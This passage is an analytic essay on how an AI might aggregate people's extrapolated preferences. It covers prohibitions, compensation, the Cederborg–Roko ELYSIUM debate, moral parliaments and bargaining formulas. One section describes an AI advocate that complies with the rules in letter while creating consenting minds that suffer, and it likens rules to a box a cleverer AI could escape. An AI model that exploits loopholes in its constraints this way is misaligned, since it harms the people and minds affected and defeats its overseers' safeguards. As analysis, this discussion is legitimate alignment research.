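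Nobody has measured *c* for anyone's extrapolated preferences. It is probably close to zero for differences of taste. Many people would put it above 1 for a share full of suffering minds, and they may be right.

### Prohibitions and payments

The usual first answer is a short list of universal prohibitions. It bans uses that nearly everyone hates and few people want, so it removes many objections while frustrating few people. It won't satisfy the Preservers, because they object to building, and the Expanders could hardly accept a ban on it.

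Even the easy cases depend on definitions. *The ELYSIUM Proposal*, which gives each person a separate utopia run by an AI advocate, forbids "unwanted torture". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on torture also counts an act as torture only if the victim is defenceless and does not consent, so burning someone with a hot iron is not torture if they agreed to it. The entry also considers a prisoner who has to listen while a friend is tortured next door. The philosopher Michael Davis denies that inflicting extreme mental suffering this way is necessarily torture.

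Lawyers can exploit such gaps. In *Torture*, Bernstein notes that the United Nations convention on torture omits non-state torturers and torture for sadistic pleasure. He also describes how US Assistant Attorney General Bybee interpreted "severe pain" so strictly that the ban hardly applied to anything. Bybee counted mental suffering only if it was long-term, so nobody could establish that an act was torture until well afterwards. A superintelligent advocate with a strong motive could presumably exploit gaps in a treaty much better than a government lawyer can.

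Compensating a group for abstaining addresses some objections that a prohibition can't. Prude might agree to read the book if Lewd promises not to, and both would prefer this to the outcome of their separate choices. Many critics of Sen think a proper account of rights should include the power to bargain them away like this. For the two groups with *c* above 1, the corresponding contract would leave the whole universe unused. This is a Pareto improvement on dividing it, which suggests that Pareto improvements aren't always desirable.

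Compensation looks better when people object to how a project works rather than to its existence. Suppose only group A objects, and group B could switch to a design that A doesn't mind and that gives B 90% as much value from each galaxy. If each group starts with half the universe, A would have to give B about 5.6% of the universe to make the switch worthwhile for B. A gains from this deal if its *c* is above about 0.11. If B has no acceptable alternative design, A has to compensate B for giving up the project entirely.

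Somebody must also enforce the contract. In Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009), one contributor points out that if Lewd later picks up the book on a whim, the state has to fine him, imprison him if he won't pay, and use violence if he resists. The parties to a galactic contract would need an enforcer that could inspect every private utopia for billions of years. And if people can be paid to abstain, they have a reason to plan things they don't want to do.

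### Cederborg and Roko on ELYSIUM

Thomas Cederborg, who studies what could go wrong if an AI successfully did what its designers aimed for, argued against rules in an exchange under *The ELYSIUM Proposal*. He assumed perfect enforcement and advocates that perfectly represent their people. In his example, Bob wants an ethical AI to build his utopia and believes that such an AI must punish heretics. Bob does not want to hurt anyone and would prefer a world without heretics or suffering. But Steve, an ordinary man, is a heretic, so Bob's advocate sets out to punish him.

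The advocate is not allowed to torture anyone, and it may create only minds that enthusiastically consent to being created. So it creates OldSteve, the person Steve would have become in certain circumstances, whom Steve regards as a version of himself. OldSteve consents because he believes he has a moral duty to exist. He suffers horribly, but because of how his own mind works, not because of anything done to him. The advocate can make many slightly different copies of him and keep them alive for a very long time without breaking any rule, even though this horrifies Steve.

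Roko replied that this would be a problem only if advocates were much more powerful than the AIs that check for aggression. Cederborg answered that power was irrelevant, because he had already assumed that those AIs enforce the rules perfectly, and the rules allowed OldSteve. He added that banning this particular trick would not help much. He compared the rules to a box that humans build to contain a cleverer AI. The AI might find a hole that no human can, so it is safer not to build an AI that wants to get out.

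Roko accepted that the AIs protecting people and the AIs pursuing people's wishes might conflict, as police and self-interest do now. But he expected separation to reduce the need for police, because most crimes involve people who are near each other, and people rarely pursue vendettas across an ocean. He also suggested that AI-assisted negotiation could produce the basic rules instead of human drafting. Cederborg replied that negotiation needs a baseline, and a reasonable-sounding baseline can give some people a hidden advantage.

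Roko's observation about crime is true of people, who have limited time and lose interest, but it is less reassuring about an advocate whose job is to care about whatever Bob cares about. Cederborg's example refutes the stated rules. His broader claim, that no rules would be good enough, relies on an analogy that is weaker if AIs as capable as the advocates write the rules. Those AIs would still need a definition of harm, though, and neither man offers one.

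They also argued about Roko's veto, which lets anyone cancel someone else's computation by giving up an equal amount of resources. Cederborg imagined ten people who want long lives and have little use for most of their resources. If everyone starts with one unit, the ten can cancel everything that nine other people are running, including the nine people themselves, and still have a tenth of a unit each. They can also threaten people one at a time, demanding changes in how each one lives. The ten give up nothing when someone obeys, and they have enough resources to kill nine people who choose death over obeying.

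The veto works the same way for a majority. In Cederborg's larger case, 55% of the population burns 90% of all resources to wipe out the holdings of the other 45%, and then uses what remains to hurt them. The Settlers could do this in the running example by giving up 45% of the universe to cancel the Expanders' and Preservers' shares, and their remaining 10% would still give them a utility indistinguishable from 1. Nothing in the example suggests that they would want to, but the veto would not deter them. Roko had hoped the veto would give everyone a reason to protect ELYSIUM, but in Cederborg's case the 45% being hurt would rather destroy it.

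Roko replied that if a group controlling 55% of everything were determined to crush the rest, it would stop anyone from building ELYSIUM, whose rules forbid that. Cederborg thought this confused uncoordinated people today with the advocates that would later act for them. A majority might also hurt a minority when it has nothing to lose, even if it doesn't care enough to take risks to do so. This seems right, and it is a good reason not to design a system in which a majority can hurt a minority with nothing to lose.

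Roko also replied that the system should ban threats, as countries ban protection rackets, while leaving room for something like civil disobedience. But the ten are not bluffing. They like obedience best, punishing a refusal second, and leaving the person alone least, so if they can't make the threat, they will carry out the punishment. The damage would be limited if a group had to give up ten units to cancel one. The Settlers could then destroy at most 5.5% of the universe, but Steve would also have to give up ten times as much to stop OldSteve's suffering.

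There is some evidence of such behaviour. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes laboratory games, including "money burning" games, in which people show they are willing to make others worse off at their own expense, apparently from envy or spite rather than to punish anyone for breaking a norm. These experiments test people as they are, and spite might not survive extrapolation. Bob's belief about heretics might, because it doesn't depend on spite.

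### What people don't know

Steve could pay to stop OldSteve's suffering only if he knew about it. Roko's "cosmic block" would let through only the results of specified tests, and a test for torture would not detect OldSteve's suffering. Blocking knowledge helps people who are upset by what they hear, but not people who care about what happens. If I want my friend to be safe, hiding my friend's accident from me doesn't satisfy that wish.

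Roko then proposed a stronger version in which Bob's advocate could not know that Steve existed. Cederborg had not expected the block to delete memories, and thought the damage would be enormous. If you lost all memory of someone, you would also forget every conversation about them, and two friends might no longer know why they had once nearly stopped speaking. Bob's advocate would have to extrapolate his wishes from the memories that remained. Bob would still want heretics punished, and his advocate could look for them through its dealings with other advocates or through Steve's effects on other people's lives.

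Roko conceded part of this. Even if Bob had forgotten Steve, Bob's advocate could create "OldEve", based on someone rather like Steve. Roko also expected most people to want a utopia full of other humans with themselves at the top. The people created for it might accept their position but would not have designed it. Banning such utopias, though, could deprive them of lives they would have enjoyed. The neatest boundary Roko could find was informed consent, perhaps with a test of how much of a mind's existence is miserable. That test would probably catch OldSteve, but Cederborg would expect the advocate to look for something it missed.

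### Rights of exit

Roko looked for a further safeguard in Scott Alexander's essay on Archipelago, an imagined world of many separate communities under a minimal government called UniGov. UniGov would enforce strict laws on child-rearing. Whatever else children learned, each would have to take a class from a UniGov representative about the other communities and how to move to one. By analogy, OldSteve should get an honest education about ELYSIUM and a chance to opt out.

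This is a sensible minimum for children. Ramsahoye would add a right to found new communities, because a right to leave is worth little if every existing community is unbearable. States own most of the land on Earth, so today's dissenters have few places to start one. In space, somebody would need to reserve resources for people who don't yet exist, and the original groups would have to accept smaller shares. He would also apply the rule against outside interference only to communities that people can freely enter and leave. If a regime trapped its members, others could intervene by targeted, non-violent means.

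OldSteve is a harder case. Cederborg points out that OldSteve lacks no information and that his suffering comes from inside, so he would sit through the class and stay. A right of exit does not help him because he would not use it, just as it does not help people whose government designed them never to want to leave. Consent to being created is particularly weak evidence that a life is good, because an advocate can search through possible minds until it finds one that will agree.

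### Leaving other-regarding preferences out

Another approach is to accept that people will have nosy preferences but not count some of them. The economist John Harsanyi, a utilitarian, based social welfare on what he called "true" preferences, those a person would have with full information, careful reasoning and a clear mind, which are close to extrapolated volition. He then excluded preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment or malice, even where they survived that test, but still counted the person's other preferences. In his view, utilitarian duties rest on goodwill towards other people, and goodwill towards one person can't oblige anybody to help him hurt another out of spite.

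This would deal with Cederborg's ten if they acted from malice, but not with Bob, who bears Steve no ill will. It also would not answer the Preservers' objection. Harsanyi recognised that a satisfactory theory would need to separate legitimate from illegitimate interests in general, but he did not have such a theory.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to a wider range of preferences in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). He distinguished personal preferences, about what people have or do themselves, from external preferences, about what others get. Suppose a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre, and some people who never swim support the pool because they admire athletes. Counting their support gives swimmers the benefit of other people's preferences as well as their own. Dworkin thought this was double counting and failed to treat people as equals, whether the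 external preference was kind or hostile.

His worry is understandable, because mild objections from enough outsiders could outweigh any benefit to a small community. If a million people each gain 1 from an unusual way of life and eight billion outsiders each mind it by 0.001, the objections add up to eight times the benefit.

Ng, an economist replying to Harsanyi, also wants social evaluation to ignore concern for others, whether altruistic or malicious, where it makes people's preferences differ from their own welfare. A Preserver's grief over a ruined galaxy would then count, but a Preserver who never heard about the ruin would lose nothing that counts, so keeping the news from Preservers would solve the problem completely. Harsanyi's view of preferences makes this hard to accept, since he thought people often care more about achieving something in the world than about how it will make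 them feel. For example, someone who gives a friend a present mainly wants to please the friend.

All this amounts to setting *c* to zero. The planner then scores an even split at 0.5 for each group, but two groups whose actual *c* is 2 would still both prefer an unused universe. They would have little reason to agree to a division that ignores most of what they care about. Sen suggested that liberty may ultimately depend less on rules for social choice than on people coming to respect one another's personal choices. Extrapolation might bring about that respect, but assuming it will means assuming much of the agreement that CEV needed in the first place.

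Discounting external preferences also excludes objections that other people might raise on OldSteve's behalf. Steve's horror is an external preference, and so is a stranger's wish that nobody should live like that. A procedure based only on preferences would then count only OldSteve's own, and he consents. Ng's focus on welfare handles this case better, because OldSteve's suffering would count even though he believes he ought to exist. But someone would then have to measure the welfare of created minds directly and give those minds standing in the decision before they exist.

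## A parliament of delegates

Each group sends delegates to the parliament, and they can bargain over anything their group cares about, including what happens in other groups' parts of the future. The parliament therefore doesn't need a rule about which preferences are legitimate. For example, the Preservers' delegates could offer votes in return for a limit on what the Expanders build, without first proving that their objection should count.

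### From moral theories to people

The idea was first proposed for a different problem, deciding what to do when you don't know which moral theory is correct. In *Moral uncertainty*, Bostrom (2009) imagines an action that adds 5 units to total happiness but lowers average happiness by 2. Someone who is sure that the total matters should do it, and someone who is sure that the average matters should not. Bostrom found it hard to see what someone should do if they think either view might be right. He couldn't simply weight the numbers by the probability that each theory is correct, because many moral theories reject maximising expected value.

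Bostrom, working with his colleague Toby Ord, suggested imagining a parliament to which each moral theory sends delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what they decide. If you were 90% confident in egoism and 10% confident in total utilitarianism, you would mostly please yourself, but the egoist delegates would give way on something the utilitarians care about a lot, so you might donate part of your income to research on existential risks. Bostrom called the parliament a metaphor and didn't think it was exactly right. Newberry and Ord (2021) set it out in full twelve years later in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*.

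According to *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Yudkowsky had already adapted the parliament from Bostrom's post in his 2016 Arbital entry. In his version, parliamentary CEV, the delegates represent billions of people instead of theories.

A parliament can also represent one person. In 2014, members of the forum LessWrong tried to formalise Bostrom's model in a thread called *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*. One of them had co-written a proposal in which several extrapolated versions of the same person vote and trade with one another. The proposal would help if, as Carlsmith worried, a single person's reflection has no unique endpoint.

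The seats in Bostrom's parliament represent mutually exclusive theories, so at most one is true, and ignoring a false theory wrongs nobody. The Preservers' 15% of the seats, by contrast, represent 15% of humanity, who lose something if the vote goes against them. This makes it more important to protect small delegations and harder to justify tricking them, as Bostrom's version does.

### Seats, motions, deals and votes

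A parliament for the running example could have 100 seats, with 55 for the Settlers, 30 for the Expanders and 15 for the Preservers. A group gains nothing by splitting, since two Preserver parties would still have 15 delegates between them. Newberry and Ord regard this as an advantage over following the most probable theory. Someone might be 10% sure of egoism and 90% sure of utilitarianism, but divide that 90% evenly among ten versions of it. Egoism would then be the most probable theory, at 10% against 9% for each version, and the person would have to follow it despite being 90% sure it is wrong.

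Delegates vote on motions, each with a list of options. Before a vote, they can trade their support on one motion for support on another, propose new options, or agree to back a compromise. Each delegate then votes for one option per motion.

Newberry and Ord tentatively prefer proportional-chances voting, in which an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning. The probabilities are calculated as in a random-dictator lottery, but they avoid that name because a ballot may name a compromise instead of anybody's favourite. A bloc with 55% of the votes can ignore everyone else under majority voting, but under proportional-chances voting every vote for an outcome the bloc dislikes makes that outcome more likely, so it has a reason to bargain even with small minorities.

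Newberry and Ord give the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry, listed from most to least enjoyable for her. She has 40% credence in a view on which only human welfare matters, 30% in one on which pigs also matter but clams don't, 10% in one on which all animals matter, and 20% in an absolute rule against eating pork. The pie is best under her most probable theory. The linguine has the best chance of being permissible, at 50%. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would probably choose the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it.

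That isn't obvious, because only the ten delegates for all animals strongly object to the linguine. The 20 delegates who oppose pork would accept either dish, and the other 70 prefer linguine to curry, so the ten would need something to offer in return. The example doesn't include utilities, so we can't work out what deal they could get.

The parliament has a clearer advantage over a method that scores each option under each theory, weights the scores by each theory's probability and adds them up. A theory on which killing an insect is as bad as killing a person could dominate that sum even if you thought it almost certainly false. In a parliament, that theory would have only a few delegates, who could concentrate on insects but wouldn't get extra votes for caring more. People who refuse to trade their values against anything wouldn't get extra votes either.

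### Why all three groups prefer M

Suppose the delegates fail to agree and everyone votes for their own group's favourite. The result is a lottery with a 55% chance of S, a 30% chance of E and a 15% chance of P. Its value to the Settlers is 0.55 × 1 + 0.30 × 0 + 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.64. The same calculation gives 0.41 for the Expanders and 0.26 for the Preservers. The mixed settlement M is worth 0.9 to the Settlers, 0.5 to the Expanders and 0.6 to the Preservers, so all three groups prefer it to the lottery.

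The Settlers would have won a majority vote outright, so they had no reason to accept M. Now they do, mainly because the Expanders' votes give the Settlers' worst future a 30% chance. The Preservers' votes worry them less, since P is worth 0.6 to them. A group's bargaining power depends partly on how much the others dread the future it favours. As Cederborg has pointed out, this gives hostile voters an advantage.

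Preferring M to the lottery isn't enough to make anyone vote for it. The table shows what each group can expect under different voting patterns, assuming that anyone who doesn't vote for M votes for their own favourite.

| Who votes for M | Settlers | Expanders | Preservers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| Everyone | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Everyone except the Settlers | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
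| Everyone except the Expanders | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| Everyone except the Preservers | 0.86 | 0.43 | 0.66 |

Once the other two groups have agreed to vote for M, each group does better by breaking its word. The Expanders, for instance, would get 0.65 instead of 0.50. Whatever the others do, a group that moves a vote from M to its own favourite makes that favourite more likely. If delegates can't make binding promises, they will all do this and return to the lottery, which they all like less than M.

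Even with binding promises, the Preservers might hold out, hoping that the Settlers and Expanders will make a deal without them. The Settlers and Expanders would still gain a little from such a deal, and the Preservers would get 0.66 by staying out but only 0.60 by joining. The others could respond by making their promises conditional on everybody signing.

M isn't the only possible deal either. The Settlers could insist that 20 of the 100 votes go to S and 80 to M, which would give the three groups 0.92, 0.44 and 0.52. Everyone still does better than in the lottery, but the Settlers now get more of the benefit. The lottery is the baseline for negotiation, but it doesn't determine which improvement the delegates will choose. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024) use formal bargaining theory to address this question in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*.

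### Delegates who misunderstand the vote

A real lottery would be an alarming way to decide the long-term future, because if the talks failed, there would be a 15% chance of the Preservers' future, which 85% of people don't want. Bostrom's solution is to let the delegates believe that the vote is a lottery, when in fact the option with the most votes wins. The delegates then have the same reasons to compromise, but the outcome doesn't depend on chance. Newberry and Ord use the same method. They accept that members of a real parliament would eventually discover the deception, but the designer of an imaginary parliament can assume that its delegates never do.

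This works well in the example if everyone votes for M. If the talks fail, S wins with 55 votes and the Expanders get 0.2, about half the 0.41 they expected. The parliament protects minorities only as long as the majority believes in the lottery and is willing to bargain. A contributor to the 2014 discussion suggested representing theories with absolute rules as delegates who always vote for the one permitted option and never trade. If such a theory has more than half the seats, it decides every vote, whereas in a real lottery it would sometimes lose.

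The hidden count can also leave a group worse off than the baseline. Suppose two groups have 60 and 40 seats, and each values its own favourite at 1 and the other's at 0. A compromise is worth 0.55 to both. The baseline lottery is worth 0.6 to the larger group and 0.4 to the smaller one, so the larger group won't accept the compromise by itself. It might agree to 80 votes for the compromise and 20 for its own favourite. In a lottery, that would be worth 0.64 to the larger group and 0.44 to the smaller one. But when the votes are counted, the compromise wins and the larger group gets 0.55, less than the 0.6 it would have had by refusing.

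Newberry and Ord claim that parliaments find compromises which a weighted sum of scores tends to miss. This is true in the example above, where a weighted sum would choose the larger group's favourite, which scores 0.6, over the compromise, which scores 0.55. But if the compromise were worth only 0.45 to each group, no mixture that included it could beat the lottery for both groups. Delegates who care only about expected utility would therefore reject it, although cautious people might still like it and some other kind of parliament might choose it.

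The deception is particularly awkward in parliamentary CEV, because Arbital describes extrapolated people as knowing everything the AI knows, which presumably includes how it counts votes. The designers would have to either keep that fact from the delegates, which means extrapolating people less fully, or hold a real lottery.

### One vote on everything, or many votes

Voting on one issue at a time can lead a parliament back to where it started. Suppose groups X, Y and Z each have a third of the seats, and three bills would each open one region of space to settlement. Each bill is worth 1 to two of the groups and −3 to the other, perhaps because that group wanted to leave the region alone.

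| | Bill 1 | Bill 2 | Bill 3 | All three bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | +1 | −3 | +1 | −1 |
| Y | +1 | +1 | −3 | −1 |
| Z | −3 | +1 | +1 | −1 |

If the groups vote on each bill separately, without trading votes, each bill passes by two groups to one. All three groups are then worse off than if no bill had passed, so they would vote unanimously to repeal all the bills. After that, a majority would again want to pass Bill 1.

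A single vote on all three bills can avoid this. Each group's favourite package is the two bills it likes, which is worth 2 to that group and −2 to each of the others. A lottery over the three packages is therefore worth about −0.67 to each group, so they would all prefer to pass nothing.

Newberry and Ord make a similar point with three theories whose combined rankings form a cycle, as in Condorcet's paradox. They call the resulting inconsistency a major theoretical defect. If the parliament takes decisions separately, delegates can't concede minor issues in exchange for ones they care about more, so the series of decisions may be worse for everyone than another they could have chosen. Deciding everything at once would solve this, but nobody can work out what the parliament would then decide. Newberry and Ord settle for convening it on well-defined questions with non-trivial moral stakes.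 They think some inconsistency is nearly unavoidable if the parliament is to keep extreme theories under control.

A single vote seems to suit an AI that must choose between whole futures better than it suits a person planning a lifetime of dinners. But even ten yes-or-no bills make 1,024 possible packages, and delegates can't always judge the bills one by one. In an example from the LessWrong thread, one bill declares that cows are people and another forbids eating people. A delegate who opposes cannibalism but likes beef can't decide on the second bill without knowing whether the first will pass. Voting on everything at once could also make any mistake permanent.

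Voting on issues separately can help minorities. *Complexities of Majority Voting* points out that, except on a single question with two answers, there are probably several different majorities. The Preservers might lose on settlement but win on how to treat animals. If they can trade votes between issues, they can also give up what matters less to them. One participant in the LessWrong thread thought that delegates would trade away all their other votes for support on the one issue they cared about most. Each issue would then be decided by the people who put it first, but almost nobody would be left to defend something that everyone ranked second.

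### Who writes the ballot?

Bostrom admitted in a comment, reproduced in the LessWrong thread, that he and Ord had no rule for setting the agenda. This matters because if the ballot offers only S and E, the Preservers will vote with the Settlers and S will win the hidden count by 70 to 30, even though M was available. Letting delegates add options would prevent this, but somebody would still have to decide when the list is complete.

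The order of votes can matter as much as what is being voted on. In a Condorcet cycle, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the chair can choose the winner by setting the order. C wins if A faces B first, and A wins if B faces C first. One commenter on LessWrong proposed holding all the votes at once, because delegates would otherwise bargain over where each bill stood on the agenda. Another suggested letting delegates sell their votes outright. A delegate who has sold a vote can't take it back, whereas one who has received a favour on Bill 3 may see no reason to return it on Bill 4 without an enforceable contract.

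Near-identical options can split the vote under the hidden count. Suppose there are two versions of S that differ only in the layout of the towns, and the Settlers divide 28 to 27 between them. E then wins with the Expanders' 30 votes, although 70% of the delegates prefer either version of S to E. The Settlers see no need to agree on one version because they think they are in a real lottery, where the two versions would still have a combined 55% chance. Contributors on LessWrong suggested approval voting, or repeated rounds that eliminate the least popular option. In the second proposal, the delegates would forget each round before the next, so they would always believe it was the only vote.

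Delegates have little to bargain with when they face a single decision between two options. In an example from the first reply in the thread, one theory says that A is vastly worse than B, while a slightly more probable theory says that A is a tiny bit better. The parliament chooses A, which the commenter thought a pretty terrible result. Someone proposed that delegates negotiate before they know which decisions will come up, so that they could agree to give way wherever the other side has much more at stake. Someone else suggested adding dummy bills to the agenda, so that delegates could make concessions on decisions that would never take effect. This would deceive the delegates a second time, since the side that gave way on A would receive nothing real in return.

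The most serious problem in the thread is that a majority of the parliament could exclude the minority from its successor. Suppose an AI whose values come from such a parliament is designing a more powerful AI, and someone proposes that the new one represent only some of the current members. Everyone it would represent has a reason to vote yes. In the running example, the Settlers and Preservers could exclude the Expanders by 70 votes to 30. A participant in two workshops in Boston reported that people there had looked for a voting system that reliably prevents this, but nothing they tried worked. Delegates could promise in advance never to support such proposals, but those who expected to be the first to exclude others might refuse.

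### Attempts to build one

In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) trained software agents on simple grid versions of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is about to hit a number of people, and the agent can let it happen or divert the trolley towards someone else. A utilitarian theory counts all harms equally, while a deontological theory counts only those the agent causes.

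The first method, Nash voting, gives each theory's delegate a budget of votes to cast for or against actions. The agent takes the action with the highest total after weighting the votes by the theories' probabilities. When there was only one decision to make, both delegates used all their votes, so the agent followed the more probable theory however many lives were at stake. When the agent faced two trolleys in succession, without knowing how many people the second would threaten, the delegates saved some votes if little was at stake in the first.

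A harder version has a middle option. The agent can push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people, or let it hit X people. The scores are as follows.

| | Push the man | Divert towards two | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian theory | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Deontological theory | −4 | −1 | 0 |

When X is large, diverting the trolley is a natural compromise, but agents trained with Nash voting almost never chose it. This is to be expected from the example with M, since the theories were competing for control and couldn't make binding deals. When Ecoffet and Lehman trained each theory without information about which opponent it faced, the agent sometimes compromised.

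Their other method, variance voting, doesn't allow tactics. The software rescales each theory's scores so that they vary equally on average, then adds them up, weighted by the theories' probabilities. It found the compromise easily, but adding an option that scored badly under both theories could change its decisions. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" action to the simple trolley problem, scoring −300 for the utilitarian theory and −10 for the deontological one. The agent never chose doomsday, but in many cases it switched from diverting the trolley to doing nothing. The −300 made the utilitarian scores vary much more, so rescaling them shrank the difference between the other two options.

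Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler designed an "automated parliament" of language models. Each delegate represents a moral perspective and has three models. One writes an answer, another edits the other delegates' answers, and the third scores the results. The answer with the highest weighted score wins. They tested only the scoring, using Claude, ChatGPT and Bard (now Gemini). Each model saw 40 worked examples and then scored 20 new answers from deontological, utilitarian and virtue-ethical points of view. For comparison, the same models gave each answer a single score without seeing any examples.

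The error, measured as the sum of squared differences from scores chosen by people, fell from 4.60 to 2.98 for Claude, from 12.23 to 3.39 for Bard and from 10.6 to 3.78 for ChatGPT. The comparison overstates the parliament's advantage. People had usually given each answer three different scores, and a single number can't match all three, so even the best possible single scores would have left an error of about 2.8. The worked examples may explain much of the remaining difference. The test gives no evidence about whether delegates like these could negotiate a good compromise.

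*Rethink Priorities' Moral Parliament Tool* (Shiller, 2024) introduced a program for dividing a charity budget. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, describes each worldview by how much importance it gives to different kinds of beneficiary, to present and future people, to creating good or preventing harm, to different sorts of value, and to risk. The program scores 19 hypothetical projects for each worldview. The user sets the number of delegates for each worldview and chooses how to combine their judgements. The delegates can represent either one donor's uncertainty or the people a decision affects.

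The organisation modelled the effective altruism movement as a parliament, using a 2019 survey of its members, and gave about two thirds of the seats to varieties of utilitarianism. The parliament's recommendations for nine of the projects varied greatly with the decision method. Following the most probable worldview sent the money to reducing global catastrophic risks. Maximising the weighted average of the scores favoured work on AI risk and shrimp welfare, and ranked-choice voting favoured shrimp welfare. Approval voting and Nash bargaining, a formal substitute for negotiation, both spread the money across several causes.

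Nash bargaining and approval voting gave different results in another test, in which every worldview had equal representation. One of the projects, the Cassandra Fund, which raises public awareness of existential threats, did badly under both methods at first. When Rethink Priorities assumed that the fund's success would do ten times as much good, Nash bargaining favoured it but approval voting still did not.

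## Bargaining and the strength of preferences

The lottery gives all three delegations a reason to accept M, but they would also all accept a mixture of 80 votes for M and 20 for S, which suits the Settlers better. Economists have formulas for choosing one of the deals that everyone would accept. These formulas use the strength of each group's preferences, which a ranking leaves out, and the best-known ones don't require comparing one group's satisfaction with another's.

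### Two formulas for choosing a deal

The mathematician John Nash proposed the standard formula in 1950. Write *u* for the utility a group gets from a deal and *d* for its utility at the baseline, so that *u* − *d* is its gain. The Nash solution is the deal with the largest product of gains, among deals that leave nobody below the baseline. For groups of different sizes, a weighted version raises each gain to the power *w*, the group's share of the population:

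(*u*₁ − *d*₁)^(*w*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)^(*w*₂) × (*u*₃ − *d*₃)^(*w*₃)

With the lottery as the baseline, S, E and P each leave two groups worse off, so M is the only one of the four futures that qualifies. M's gains are 0.26 for the Settlers, 0.09 for the Expanders and 0.34 for the Preservers, and their weighted product is about 0.197. A mixture of 80 votes for M and 20 for S has gains of 0.28, 0.03 and 0.26, and its weighted product is only 0.142. The Settlers gain 0.02 more than under M, but the Expanders lose two thirds of their gain, and a product falls quickly when one of its factors nears zero. No other mixture of the four futures has a higher weighted product than M.

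Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, list the four conditions that only the unweighted Nash solution satisfies:

- Rescaling one party's utilities makes no difference.
- No available deal is better for somebody and worse for nobody.
- Parties with the same utilities and the same baseline get the same result.
- Removing an option that would have lost makes no difference.

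Another argument comes from haggling. Suppose two parties take turns making offers, and each delay leaves them both slightly worse off. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that as the parties become more patient, the advantage of making the first offer disappears and the agreed split approaches the Nash solution.

The fourth condition is the most doubtful. If you find out that you could have had far more, you may reasonably raise your demands, even if the better option was never going to win. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which two economists published in 1975, takes account of this. Write *b* for the most a group could get from any deal the others would accept. Each group then gets the same fraction of its largest possible gain:

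(*u*₁ − *d*₁)/(*b*₁ − *d*₁) = (*u*₂ − *d*₂)/(*b*₂ − *d*₂) = (*u*₃ − *d*₃)/(*b*₃ − *d*₃)

The two solutions can differ even in a simple case. Two parties divide one unit of resources and get nothing if they fail to agree. One has a linear preference and values a share *x* at *x*. The other has diminishing returns and values the remainder at √(1 − *x*). The Nash solution gives the linear party two thirds. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives it 0.618, which leaves both parties with a utility of 0.618.

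In the running example, the largest gains available from acceptable deals are 0.29 for the Settlers, 0.23 for the Expanders and 0.41 for the Preservers. M gives them 90%, 38% and 83% of those gains, so the Expanders can object. With three parties, making the fractions equal can leave everyone worse off than necessary, so a natural adjustment is to raise the lowest fraction as far as possible. The result is roughly a 90% chance of M and a 10% chance of E, worth 0.81, 0.55 and 0.54 to the three groups.

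### How the baseline changes the deal

The choice of formula changes the result by about ten percentage points here, but the choice of baseline, meaning what happens if the talks fail, can change it completely. This table shows the results of the Nash product, weighted by population, for six baselines. The lottery by existing power uses the invented shares of 20%, 75% and 5% from the earlier discussion of how to divide resources.

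| If the talks fail | Settlers | Expanders | Preservers | Resulting deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every group gets its worst result | 0 | 0 | 0 | M |
| Lottery by population | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.26 | M |
| Coin toss between S and P | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 94% M, 6% P |
| Lottery by existing power | 0.23 | 0.79 | 0.09 | 37% M, 63% E |
| Nobody settles space | 0.60 | 0 | 1 | P |
| Majority vote | 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | S |

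A baseline of doing nothing gives 15% of the population exactly what they want and a veto over everything else, so it isn't neutral. A baseline set by majority vote gives the Settlers the same advantage.

Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, thinks real bargains must depend on power. A side that expects to have a 75% chance of winning a fight won't accept a deal worth much less to it than that chance, whatever its share of the population. He dislikes this conclusion but sees no alternative. The designers of an imaginary parliament can avoid this problem by choosing the baseline themselves, though they still have to persuade powerful groups to let them build the parliament.

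### Bargaining between moral theories

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use the weighted Nash product to decide what someone should do when they are unsure which moral theory is true. The parties are moral theories, and the exponents are the probabilities the person assigns to them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest choosing a baseline that leads to sensible answers, since there is no fact about what would happen if two theories failed to agree. Their candidates include each theory's worst available result, the random-dictator lottery, and something independent of both, such as doing nothing.

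An alternative to bargaining is to add up each theory's scores, weighted by the theory's probability. Some people hoped bargaining would be better at finding compromises. Suppose two theories value three options at (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1), and the baseline is zero for both. Maximizing the Nash product picks the middle option whenever each theory's probability is between 30% and 70%. Adding up the weighted scores picks it over the same range, so this case gives no reason to prefer bargaining.

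Like Bostrom's parliament, bargaining does rather badly with only two options. In the lecture slides *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves considers someone who is 90% sure that eating meat is permissible and slightly better than abstaining, and 10% sure that it is seriously wrong. The Nash solution is to eat meat with 90% probability. This can't reflect how serious the wrong would be, because multiplying either theory's utilities by any positive number leaves the solution unchanged.

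More options help because they can reveal that one issue matters more than another under a given theory. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a million dollars to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is evenly divided between total utilitarianism, under which the donation is the main issue, and common-sense morality, under which the killing is. Each cell gives the utilitarian score followed by the common-sense score.

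| | Kill one | Let two die |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce extinction risk | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
| Help homeless people | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If the theories bargain over both decisions together, they let two die and spend the money on extinction risk, an outcome each theory values at 9. If they bargain over each decision separately, the formula recommends two coin tosses, which are worth 0 on average to each theory. This is vote trading again, so the answer depends on how somebody divides Jenny's life into decisions.

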